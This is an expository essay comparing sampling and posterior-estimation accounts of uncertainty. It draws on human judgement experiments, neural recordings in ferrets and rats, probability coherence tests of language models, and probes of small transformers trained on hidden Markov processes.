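Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the length of a poem given that a friend has just quoted line 5. They covered eight topics, including cake baking times, film takings and human life spans, with 126 to 197 people per topic. The median answers closely followed those of a Bayesian model, which for most topics used the real-world distribution as its prior. Vul and colleagues show that the spread of people's answers roughly matched the spread of the posterior, although guesses about life spans varied less. If everyone had computed the best single answer and then made small errors, the answers would have clustered around it.

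Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, offered a much less flattering explanation. They simulated people who know almost nothing about each topic and use a crude rule:

1. Recall two examples of the thing in question, such as two poems.
2. Discard any example that is too small to be relevant. If the question is about line 7, a poem of 5 lines is no use.
3. Answer with the smallest example that remains.
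4. If none remains, add 30% to the number in the question.

The medians of these simulated crowds fitted the human medians better than the Bayesian model did on six of the eight topics. One of the two exceptions was life spans, where the rule predicts that a 96-year-old will live to 124.8. They fixed this by cutting the 30% to 3% for that topic, which is sensible, but they made the change after seeing the misfit. The simulated answers varied no more than the human ones. Mozer and colleagues concluded that the crowd could be accurate while each individual has only a crude idea of the distribution.

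Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) replied with an experiment in which each answer determined the next question. If someone predicts that a poem has 12 lines, the next question is about a randomly chosen line up to the twelfth, and this repeats for many rounds. If the person samples each answer from the posterior, the answers eventually follow that person's prior, whatever the first question was. If the person remembers only two poems, of 5 and 12 lines, a question about one of the first five lines eventually produces the answer 5. Every later question is then about one of those five lines, so the answer stays at 5. Participants' actual answers were inconsistent with this two-example model and suggested that individuals have fairly detailed knowledge.

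This seems to me the stronger side of the dispute, but it is a dispute about what people know.

A person can know the full distribution of poem lengths and still think of only one length when asked. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people remember little about the distribution, but it doesn't show how many hypotheses they have in mind during a single guess.

### Asking the same person twice

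Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people for figures they were unlikely to know, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. In both cases the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Averaging in an immediate second guess added about a tenth as much accuracy as averaging in somebody else's guess, and a delayed one added about a third as much.

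The benefit of averaging two guesses depends on how much error they share. If each guess has error variance σ² and the errors have correlation ρ, the average has error variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, which is half of σ² when the errors are independent and equal to σ² when they are identical. Vul and colleagues describe repeated guesses as having independent errors, like independent samples, but the small benefit of an immediate second guess means that most of the error was shared.

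Averaging also helps if a person has one fixed estimate and reports it carelessly. However, careless reporting alone does not explain why the benefit grows over three weeks. A fixed posterior with a random choice at the end does not explain it either, and neither does a sampler that draws afresh for every guess, because both should produce equally independent guesses with or without the delay. All three accounts need an extra assumption, most plausibly that people remember their first guess and stay close to it. Forgetting then explains the effect of the delay, and the results are no longer evidence for sampling over the alternatives.

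Psychologists also use the word "sample" more loosely than the distinction between samplers and estimators requires. *Attention as Inference* (Vul, Hanus and Kanwisher, 2009) starts from theories in which the mind holds several hypotheses at once, each with its own probability, and contrasts this with the discrete answers people give, which its subtitle calls "all-or-none samples". But a person who holds all the probabilities and draws only the final answer at random is a posterior estimator, so evidence that people's answers are samples doesn't necessarily show that they think by sampling hypotheses.

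### Keeping a guess until it fails

Denison, Bonawitz, Gopnik and Griffiths (2013) found that children also choose each hypothesis with a frequency close to its posterior probability. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) asked how a child might do this without weighing every hypothesis after every new observation.

In one of their tasks, red blocks activate a machine on five trials out of six, green blocks on three and blue blocks on one. The experimenter then produces a block that has lost its colour and places it on the machine several times. After each result, the learner guesses the colour. A learner can get the right frequencies as follows:

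1. Draw a first guess from the prior.
2. Observe a result, and work out how probable it was if the current guess is correct.
3. Keep the guess with that probability.
4. Otherwise, draw a new guess from the posterior given all the results so far. The new guess may be the same as the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the evidence is deterministic, step 3 reduces to keeping the guess until it fails, then replacing it.

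Suppose the three colours are equally probable at first and the block activates the machine. The posterior is then 5/9 for red, 3/9 for green and 1/9 for blue. A learner who guessed red keeps that guess with probability 5/6 and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior, so its total chance of guessing red again is 0.926. The chance of moving to red is 0.278 from green and 0.463 from blue. These three figures average 0.556, or 5/9, which is the posterior probability of red. Across many learners, the guesses therefore follow Bayes' rule, even though each learner is biased towards keeping its previous guess.

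The same holds for any set of hypotheses. Let P(h) be the share of learners who hold h before a new result d, P′(h) the correct posterior afterwards, and Z = Σ P(h) p(d|h) the share who keep their guess. The share holding h afterwards is

P(h) p(d|h) + (1 − Z) P′(h) = Z P′(h) + (1 − Z) P′(h) = P′(h)

The first step uses Bayes' rule, which says that P(h) p(d|h) = Z P′(h).

Bonawitz and colleagues compared win-stay, lose-sample with an algorithm that draws a fresh guess from the posterior after every result. In the example, a learner who draws afresh guesses red with probability 0.556 whatever the previous guess was, while a win-stay, lose-sample learner who had already guessed red does so again with probability 0.926. They report that the behavior of adults and preschoolers was consistent with win-stay, lose-sample in three experiments, one with deterministic evidence and two involving chance.

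This dependence between guesses is better evidence for sampling than guess frequencies that match the posterior. A posterior estimator that makes a fresh random choice each time behaves just like the independent sampler, and independent response noise would not make successive guesses more alike. But people may repeat an answer because they want to seem consistent, even if they are tracking all three colours. An experimenter could test this by asking for bets on all the colours after each guess. A committed learner should bet heavily on the current guess, while an estimator's bets should follow the posterior.

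The order of the evidence can also affect people's guesses. In a version of the number game by Thaker and colleagues, people who first saw 30, 31 and 33 tended to settle on the rule "numbers around 30" and keep it after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came near the end, people settled on "multiples of three" and disregarded the 31. An exact posterior over a fixed rule would be the same in both cases, because the seven numbers are the same.

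*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this effect with a program that keeps a limited pool of hypotheses and uses a language model to revise them as numbers arrive. Thaker's participants anchored more strongly when they also had to memorise other numbers, and shrinking the program's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 had a similar effect. This supports the idea that people can keep only a limited number of hypotheses in mind, but even the smaller pool holds far more than a single guess. An estimator that gives early examples too much weight could also produce order effects.

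### When one sample is enough

Vul and colleagues argue that drawing very few samples can be a good use of time. Consider a choice between two options, where the more probable one is correct with probability p. An ideal chooser always picks it. A sampler draws k hypotheses from the posterior and goes with the majority. If q is the probability that the majority favours the better option, the sampler is correct with probability

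qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p. If p is 0.7, the sampler is right 58% of the time and the ideal chooser 70%. The gap is smaller when p is close to 0.5, because neither does much better than guessing, and when p is close to 1, because one sample almost always gives the right answer.

To compare strategies over many decisions, Vul and colleagues assume that all values of p from 0.5 to 1 are equally common, so the ideal chooser is right 75% of the time. The table shows the results for a sampler if each sample takes a tenth as long as carrying out the choice. The rewards are totals over the time needed to carry out 100 choices without sampling.

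| Samples per choice | Correct | Reward: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Reward: 1 if right, −1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 60.6 | 30.3 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.8 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 47.6 | 28.6 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the accuracy that thinking can add. If mistakes carry no penalty, three samples beat one only when acting takes more than 39 times as long as sampling. If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the threshold is 9, close to the 10 that Vul and colleagues give. They also say that, without a penalty, a first sample is worthwhile once acting takes about 2 times as long as sampling, but their assumptions put that threshold at 3. They find much the same for choices among up to 32 options, although the best number of samples rises to as many as 75 when sampling takes very little time compared with acting.

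The argument assumes that people can draw correct samples from the posterior, with a fixed amount of effort per sample. In a hard problem, finding even one good hypothesis may take most of the work. The calculation also shows only that sampling would be sensible, so Vul and colleagues looked for evidence that people adjust their effort to the stakes. Across 25 experiments on repeated choices, people came closer to always choosing the better option when more money depended on it (r = 0.61).

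One explanation for the effect of higher stakes is that people take more samples when it matters. If someone samples until one option is two samples ahead, an option with a probability of 0.7 wins with probability 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845. But someone who knows the exact probability of 0.7 and chooses randomly at a temperature of 0.5 also picks that option with probability 0.845. The two methods match exactly at every probability, so higher stakes could lead to more samples or to a less random final choice.

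### Judgements near the middle vary most

When people give the probability of the same event several times, their answers vary most if the average is near 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe a sampling model of this, the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020. To judge the chance of rain, say, a person imagines N days and counts the rainy ones, x. Because a few imagined days are weak evidence, the person moderates the result with a prior, as though there had been β more rainy days and β more dry ones. The answer is (x + β)/(N + 2β). If the person's underlying probability is θ, then

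average answer = (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)²

With ten imagined days and β = 1, answers have a standard deviation of 0.13 when the underlying probability is 0.5. When the underlying probability is 0.1, answers average 0.17 and have a standard deviation of 0.08.

The pull towards the middle also makes answers about related events incoherent. For any events A and B, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should equal zero. In the model, each of the three answers contains an extra β/(N + 2β), here 0.083. Two of these extras are added and one is subtracted, so the total averages 0.083. Sums that add as many answers as they subtract average zero, and people's answers follow this pattern.

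In an older model by Costello and Watts, noise causes the same bias. If a person misreads each imagined day with probability d, the average answer is (1 − 2d)θ + d. Setting d = β/(N + 2β) makes this equal to the Bayesian Sampler's average, so these sums cannot be used to tell the two models apart.

Both models involve samples, but if a person had an exact probability and reported it noisily, their reports would also vary most near 0.5. For example, small noise of constant size in the log-odds makes the standard deviation about 2.8 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.1, while sampling makes it 1.7 times as large. A peak near 0.5 is therefore not enough to show sampling. The evidence has to come from the exact shape of the curve and from whether one choice of N and β explains both the bias and the variation.

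### Asking a language model again

Zhu and Griffiths looked for the same patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society, and asked for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B". They sent each prompt five times at a temperature of 1 to measure how much the answers varied.

The answers were incoherent in the same way as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs were near zero, and the others moved further from zero as the imbalance grew. The answers varied most for mid-range probabilities. Larger models gave more coherent and less variable answers. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the results don't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from the noise model, but they favour the Bayesian Sampler because next-token prediction can be written as an average over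 a posterior.

This argument does not show that the models sample hypotheses. In Zhu and Griffiths's comparison, the prompt plays the role of a person's imagined samples. Because the prompt was the same in all five repeats, the comparison might explain a bias, but not why the answers vary. The random choice of output tokens can account for all of that variation. The peak in the middle also comes partly from the scale, since answers between 0 and 1 with an average of m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m).

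All four models are now old, and newer ones can be far more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a related test on seven current models. In one item, sources that are either careful or careless give conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked in separate calls for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct probability of closure is the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each case: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A coherent model's answers should have the same relationship, even if they are wrong.

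GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. In log-odds, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model. Direct answers tended to be higher than the implied values in Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and lower in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Potash takes this difference in direction as a sign that the errors come from each model's training rather than a shared heuristic. That fits poorly with Zhu and Griffiths's suggestion that human-like incoherence is inherent to models trained on next-token prediction, although the two studies tested different rules of probability.

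Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate errors that persist across wordings from errors that change with them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, 0.26, and rewording a question shifted the gap by about the same amount in both. But GLM's gaps scattered around zero, while Gemini's scattered around other values, so part of Gemini's incoherence remained whatever the wording. Such scatter would appear if irrelevant wording determined which hypothesis a model adopted. However, Potash sent each wording only once, so the scatter also includes the randomness of the models' written reasoning. The scatter was large for Grok 4.7 even when the prompt stated every probability, which suggests calculation errors more than draws from a posterior.

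A person's brain has changed by the second guess, because time has passed, other memories are active, and the first guess has left a trace. A second call to a language model with the same prompt starts the same computation again, so the patterns that suggest sampling in people are much weaker evidence of it in a language model. At a temperature of 1, answers follow the network's output probabilities by construction, and averaging them reduces the randomness of the token choice whatever the network did internally. Dependence between guesses is also weak evidence, because separate calls are independent and a model answering twice in one conversation can read its first answer. The argument that people take few samples because each one takes time does not apply to a single forward pass, which takes the same time whether the network considers one hypothesis or fifty.

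Researchers can give a model something like a changed state by putting its last answer into the next prompt. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) did this in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, using GPT-4 and the colours of six things, such as strawberries and lemons. In one version, GPT-4 chose between the current colour and a new one that the researchers' program proposed, and its choice became the current colour for the next round. If GPT-4 picks each colour in proportion to how well it fits "strawberry", the colours in a long chain follow the model's implied distribution for strawberries, much as the answers about poems eventually follow a person's prior. Zhu and colleagues ran four chains of 500 rounds for each object. The method assumes that choices match probabilities, so it cannot test that assumption. Also, only the text that the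 researchers put in the prompt passes from one call to the next.

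## Neural activity in the brain: samples or a code for the posterior

When an animal sees the same image repeatedly, the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) that a neuron in its visual cortex sends can vary a lot. Researchers have mostly treated this variation as noise. Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2002), in *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, suggested that it reflects uncertainty about what is in the image. On this account, which neuroscientists call neural sampling, the activity of a group of neurons is a random sample from the posterior.

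Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) developed the main rival to neural sampling, the probabilistic population code, in which the pattern of spikes across many neurons encodes a whole probability distribution at once. The brain is therefore a sampler at any one moment if it uses neural sampling, and a posterior estimator if it uses a population code that encodes the posterior.

### Two neurons and a tilted line

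Suppose an animal sees a blurred line that leans either left or right, and the posterior probability that it leans left is 0.7. Two neurons, L and R, respond to lines.

Under neural sampling, one of the two neurons is active at each moment, and the probability that it is L is 0.7. Over 20 moments, L is active about 14 times. A brain area that reads a single moment gets only "left" or "right". If the draws are independent, averaging over 20 moments estimates this probability with a standard error of 0.10.

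Under a population code, both neurons send spikes in the same short period. L sends twice as many on average when the line leans left as when it leans right, and R does the reverse. If the spikes arrive at random and both tilts were equally probable beforehand, each spike from L doubles the odds of left and each spike from R halves them:

log-odds of left = (spikes from L − spikes from R) × log 2

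Three spikes from L and two from R give odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. Suppose touch provides separate evidence about the line, and a similar pair of neurons sends five spikes for left and three for right, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Adding the spikes gives eight for left and five for right, so the combined odds are 8 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. Ma and colleagues emphasise that this would let the brain combine evidence optimally just by adding up neural activity.

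### What the two theories predict

The animal can be more certain of the line's tilt when the line has more contrast. Suppose the posterior for left rises from 0.7 to 0.95. Under neural sampling, L is active at nearly every moment, and the variance of its activity falls from 0.21 to 0.05. Under the population code, the neurons send more spikes. If the counts double from three and two to six and four, the odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Neural sampling therefore predicts less variability when the image is clearer, and the population code predicts more activity overall, but a brain could easily show both.

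Neural variability falls when a stimulus appears, but this can happen without inference. *Dynamical patterns underlying response properties of cortical circuits* explains the fall with a model in which waves and patches of activity wander across the cortex at random. A strong stimulus holds a patch in place, so the neurons in that patch fire more steadily.

The theories differ more clearly about spontaneous activity, which continues when an animal sits in the dark. Without an image, the posterior equals the prior, so under neural sampling this activity should consist of draws from the prior. Fiser, Berkes and colleagues used this account of spontaneous activity as part of their argument for sampling in *Statistically optimal perception and learning* (2010).

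If the brain's expectations fit its surroundings, the prior must equal the posterior averaged over all the images the animal sees. Suppose two images are equally common, and the probability of left is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, so the prior is 0.7. A sampler's L neuron is active 70% of the time, both in the dark and across the two images. An estimator's average is also 0.7 in both conditions, but its patterns differ because it encodes 0.7 in the dark and either 0.9 or 0.5 in the light. A match between average firing rates would therefore fit both theories, while a match between the frequencies of individual patterns would favour sampling.

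### Ferrets in the dark

Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Cortical Activity Reveals Hallmarks of an Optimal Internal Model*, looked for this match in the visual cortex of awake ferrets. An earlier abstract from the project, *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, describes the measure. The researchers recorded from 16 electrodes while the animals watched a movie or sat in complete darkness. They noted which electrodes picked up a spike in each 2-millisecond bin, which gives 65,536 possible patterns. They compared how often each pattern occurred in the two conditions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

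The abstract describes 14 ferrets aged 29 to 151 days. The 2011 paper reports that patterns of activity in the dark matched those produced by natural scenes more closely as the animals aged. After visual development, the divergence between the two was less than 1.5% of the minimum number of bits needed to encode the patterns. The match was specific to natural scenes, as moving stripes and blocks of visual noise produced patterns that differed more from those in the dark.

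Okun and others objected in 2012 that neurons in the cortex tend to become active or quiet together. If the population's overall activity fluctuates in the same way in the dark and during a movie, the firing patterns in the two conditions will look similar even if the brain has learned nothing about the world. Okun and others made artificial recordings that kept each neuron's firing rate and the distribution of overall activity but were otherwise random. In data from rats and cats, two artificial recordings diverged from each other about as much as the two real ones did.

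Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues (2013), in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations*, replied that this was the wrong comparison. If two real distributions match, their simplified versions will also match, whatever caused the original match. Fiser and colleagues instead compared artificial activity in the dark with real activity during the movie. The divergence stayed above its baseline even in adult ferrets and did not fall significantly with age (rank correlation −0.32, p = 0.25), although a correlation of that size in a small sample does not rule out some decline. These results show that finer relationships between neurons contributed to the original match.

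Okun, Yger and Harris (2013) accepted that overall activity did not explain the whole match, but denied that the rest was a sign of learning. They simulated a randomly connected network that learned nothing. Its spontaneous and driven activity diverged by 45 bits per second, compared with 74 when they replaced the spontaneous activity with an artificial version. This remaining match arose because the same connections produced both kinds of activity. They also pointed to newer experiments on ferrets whose eyelids had stayed shut until the recording. The match improved with age in these ferrets too, although some difference remained in adults.

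Fiser and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that the cortex adapts to natural scenes, whether through learning or a developmental programme, and that the remaining difference showed an effect of visual experience. They also noted that nobody had checked whether the random network would favour natural scenes over artificial ones. This is their best argument, because random connections would not obviously produce such a preference. But the central claim of neural sampling is that activity during a single image varies in line with the posterior for that image, and even a perfect match between dark and movie activity would not show this.

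The developmental pattern may not be general either. Avitan, Pujic and Mölter found the opposite in zebrafish larvae, as they report in *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development*. The basic question was still open in 2025, when Haydaroglu, Schmutz and colleagues presented a project that uses large-scale imaging to study whether spontaneous activity in the visual cortex shares the structure of evoked activity. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*, Asabuki and Clopath (2025) proposed learning rules that could give spontaneous activity the statistics of an animal's experience. Their model shows how a brain could acquire such activity, but not that real brains do.

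### Rats looking ahead

Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, compared several codes on the same recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. Its place cells fire when a rat is at particular locations. As the rat runs, they also fire in rapid sequences, six to ten times a second, that trace a short path from just behind the animal to just ahead of it. The rat's future position is less certain than its past one, so uncertainty rises during each sequence.

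Ujfalussy and Orbán simulated four codes to see how each would behave as uncertainty rose. They then looked for the same patterns in existing recordings of four rats searching for food in an arena two metres square. The recordings covered eight sessions, with 68 to 242 cells in each.

| Code | Content of one cycle | Predicted change from start to end of a cycle | Result in rats |
|---|---|---|---|
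| Mean | The single most probable path | Paths vary between cycles, but their error grows faster than this variation | Variation grew faster than error |
| Product | A distribution, from multiplying the active cells' preferred areas | Total firing falls | Firing was highest near the end |
| Distributed distributional code | A distribution, with each cell's firing showing its overlap with it | A wider range of cells fires together | No consistent change |
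| Sampling | One path, drawn at random | Variation between cycles grows faster than error | Variation grew faster than error in all eight sessions |

The mean code corresponds to a best-guess system, and the product and distributed codes to posterior estimators. Decoded paths spread out towards the end of a cycle under all four codes, so variation has to be compared with error. A best guess changes little from one cycle to the next, even when the rat's actual path turns out quite different, whereas a sampled path can change direction completely in a tenth of a second.

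The variation in the rats was larger than in any of the initial simulations. Ujfalussy and Orbán suspected that successive samples tended to differ more than independent draws would, which would cover the possible paths faster. In seven of the eight sessions, long runs of paths alternating between the left and right of the rat's actual route were more common than chance would predict.

This is better evidence for sampling than the ferret experiments, because the same data could have supported a rival code and did not. It is less clear whether the rats sampled each path roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Ujfalussy and Orbán cite experiments in which animals chose between two directions. The sequences represented both directions equally often and did not predict which one the animal would take. They suggest that the hippocampus may sample a broad range of paths, with other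 brain areas rejecting the unsuitable ones. They also relied on the natural rise in uncertainty within each cycle rather than varying uncertainty directly, for example by removing landmarks.

The result also depends on the timescale of the recording. Averaged over many cycles, a cell's firing is the same under the sampling code and the distributed code, so with a slower recording method the cells would have looked like a posterior estimator.

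### Decoding a distribution from samples

The two theories overlap in another way. Suppose the activity x of a visual neuron, measured relative to its resting level, represents the strength of some feature in the image. The brain draws x from its posterior for that feature, which has a mean of 1 if the line leans left, a mean of −1 if it leans right, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A researcher who knows all this and thinks both tilts equally probable can work out the tilt from x:

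log-odds of left = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

If x is 0.5 on one trial, the log-odds are 1 and the probability of left is 0.73. With several independent samples, the log-odds are twice their sum. The log-odds are therefore a weighted sum of activity, as they were for L and R, so the neuron meets the definition of a probabilistic population code for tilt even though its activity is a sample. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples (2018)* derives this result for a standard model in which an image is a sum of features plus noise.

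The figure of 0.73 is the researcher's uncertainty about the tilt after seeing x, and the brain need not have computed it. The brain's own posterior was about the feature, and on this trial the neuron carried only one value from it. Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues, in *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding*, trace part of the dispute to this difference. In their terms, theories of Bayesian decoding are about how the brain could recover facts about the world, such as the tilt of a line, from sensory activity. Theories of Bayesian encoding are about how neurons could carry out inference in the brain's own internal model. Neural sampling is a theory of encoding, and the evidence for population codes often comes from decoding, so both accounts can be right about the same neurons.

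Ujfalussy and Orbán also warn that a decoder always produces a spread of possible locations, even if the brain represents exactly one, because spikes are noisy and a recording includes only some of the cells. They therefore tested predictions specific to each code instead of treating a decoded distribution as evidence for any of them. Simulations with a known answer are useful for the same reason. Lengyel (2025) uses them to check a method for testing Bayesian models with neural data, including models of the visual cortex.

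### What still applies to a transformer

Most of the predictions about variability don't apply to a transformer, because its activations are the same each time it reads the same prompt, even if the prompt is ambiguous. A transformer also has no equivalent of darkness, since an empty prompt produces one fixed state rather than a stream of draws from the prior. Neither fact is evidence against sampling, because the transformer's choice of hypothesis could still depend on irrelevant wording in the prompt.

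A network without randomness can look random from outside. *Where's the Noise?* reproduces key features of spontaneous activity and variable responses in a fully deterministic simulation of a brain circuit. Such a circuit can respond differently to the same input because its state depends on earlier inputs. A transformer starts each forward pass from the text alone, so holding the text fixed removes this source of variation.

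The lesson about decoding does apply, because a probe is a decoder. Suppose a network in the number game has seen 16 and settled on squares, while its activations still record that the number was 16. A researcher trains a flexible probe on many such runs to predict the true rule. After 16, the probe's best output is the posterior probabilities, 0.581, 0.349 and 0.070, whichever rule the network has chosen, because that choice adds no information about the true rule. The probe has then computed the posterior itself, although the network was using only one hypothesis.

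## Small transformers that track a hidden process

A probe can compute a posterior that the network never computed, so a good test needs an independent standard. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on sequences from a process they designed, for which they can calculate the correct posterior after any input.

### A process with a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves at random among a few unseen states and emits a visible token at each step. Its next state depends only on its current one. A common test case, Mess3, has three states, a, b and c, and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075.

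An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a posterior over the current state, called a belief state. At each new token, the observer first adjusts the probabilities for a possible change of state, then multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the token in that state and divides by the sum of these products.

Suppose all three states are equally probable and the first token is A. The belief becomes 0.85 for a and 0.075 for each of the others. The next token is B. Before B is taken into account, the possibility of a move lowers the probability of a to 0.85 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.773 and raises b and c to 0.114 each. These are then multiplied by the probability of B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075), which gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Dividing by their total gives a belief of 0.355 for a, 0.593 for b and 0.052 for c.

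In matrix notation, the whole update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the current belief written as a row, and the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. Multiplying a row by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries.

The order of the tokens affects the posterior here, unlike the order of the examples in the number game. After the sequence BA, the posterior is 0.593 for a and 0.355 for b, because the more recent token gives more information about the current state.

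One can plot each belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the points for different sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A system that held one sampled state would always be at a corner.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They trained it only to predict the next token of Mess3, on sequences of up to ten tokens. They then calculated the correct belief b for every possible input and used linear regression to find the best map from the final residual stream a:

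b ≈ Wa + c

The decoded points reproduced the fractal in detail. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the typical error was a few hundredths. By comparison, the belief after AB is 0.54 from the nearest corner of the triangle.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

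Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. If b is the belief in a state, the next token matches that state with probability 0.114 + 0.659b. The belief is therefore a rescaled version of the next-token probabilities, so a network that held only those probabilities would pass.

The second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who has just seen a complete triple and one who has just seen the first bit of a new triple both think the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But they have different beliefs about where the process is in the triple, and these beliefs will affect their predictions one or two tokens later.

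This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. They closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95) but not those between the next-token predictions (0.31). The network therefore represented more than the posterior predictive for the next token. No single layer represented the beliefs well, so the map had to combine the residual stream from all layers.

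A network can also encode its beliefs nonlinearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand for the same process. It predicts perfectly, but a linear probe cannot recover its beliefs. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a posterior.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayesian updating takes in tokens one at a time, whereas a transformer layer processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles this difference. In such a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the result at each position separately.

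They found that attention starts with the belief an observer would have before seeing anything, then adds a separate correction for each token:

constrained belief = P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | token s) − P(state)]

Each term in the sum uses only one token. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since they appeared.

One of their versions of Mess3 is noisier than the one above. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and emits the matching token with probability 0.6. After AB, the sum gives 0.347 for a, 0.527 for b and 0.127 for c, while the exact belief is 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171. The error is larger when the tokens agree. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93 for a, while the exact belief approaches 0.82. In the trained networks, the residual stream after attention resembled the constrained beliefs, and the MLP then transformed it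 to nearly match the exact ones.

The theory also predicted that, in this version of Mess3, a token's influence would be multiplied by 0.55 with each step further back, and the attention weights shrank at that rate. If the process changes state often enough, the factor becomes negative, so a token counts for a state at one distance and against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one attention head (a unit that does its own weighting of earlier tokens) should not be enough. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head performed worse on such processes, and that adding a second head solved the problem.

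In this mechanism, every token changes the weights a little and the MLP adjusts the total, but no step selects a state. The constrained beliefs matched the network most closely when the tokens were fairly noisy. The study covered only one family of processes.

### Several hidden states at once

Realistic text has many hidden causes at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of causes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes running in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3. The network received each combination of the five outputs as a single token, with nothing to indicate that the token had parts.

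Tracking five three-state processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Tracking them separately takes two dimensions each, or ten in total, and loses no information if the processes are independent. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The beliefs about the five processes lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

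Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs about each process were no longer adequate. A token that is very improbable for one process is now probably random, which makes it weaker evidence about the other four processes too, and an exact observer has to keep track of these connections. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training at every noise level, and used more later only when the noise was high.

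Variational inference, the deterministic alternative to Monte Carlo sampling, also treats connected quantities as independent as a standard approximation. Early in training, then, these networks resembled a variational method more than a sampler.

### A hidden variable in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought the test closer to real language by having Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, write text under the control of a known hidden process. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to choose eight unrelated directions in the model's activations. He steered the model along one direction at a time as it wrote.

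The hidden state was the active direction, and the eight possible states formed a ring. At each token, the process stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbours, so each visit to a state lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens and trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on them from scratch.

The correct posterior can still be calculated because steering left no trace except in the visible text. Gemma provides the probability of each token under each of the eight directions, and the update rule used for Mess3 converts these probabilities into the posterior. An ideal observer using this posterior guessed the true state 76.2% of the time.

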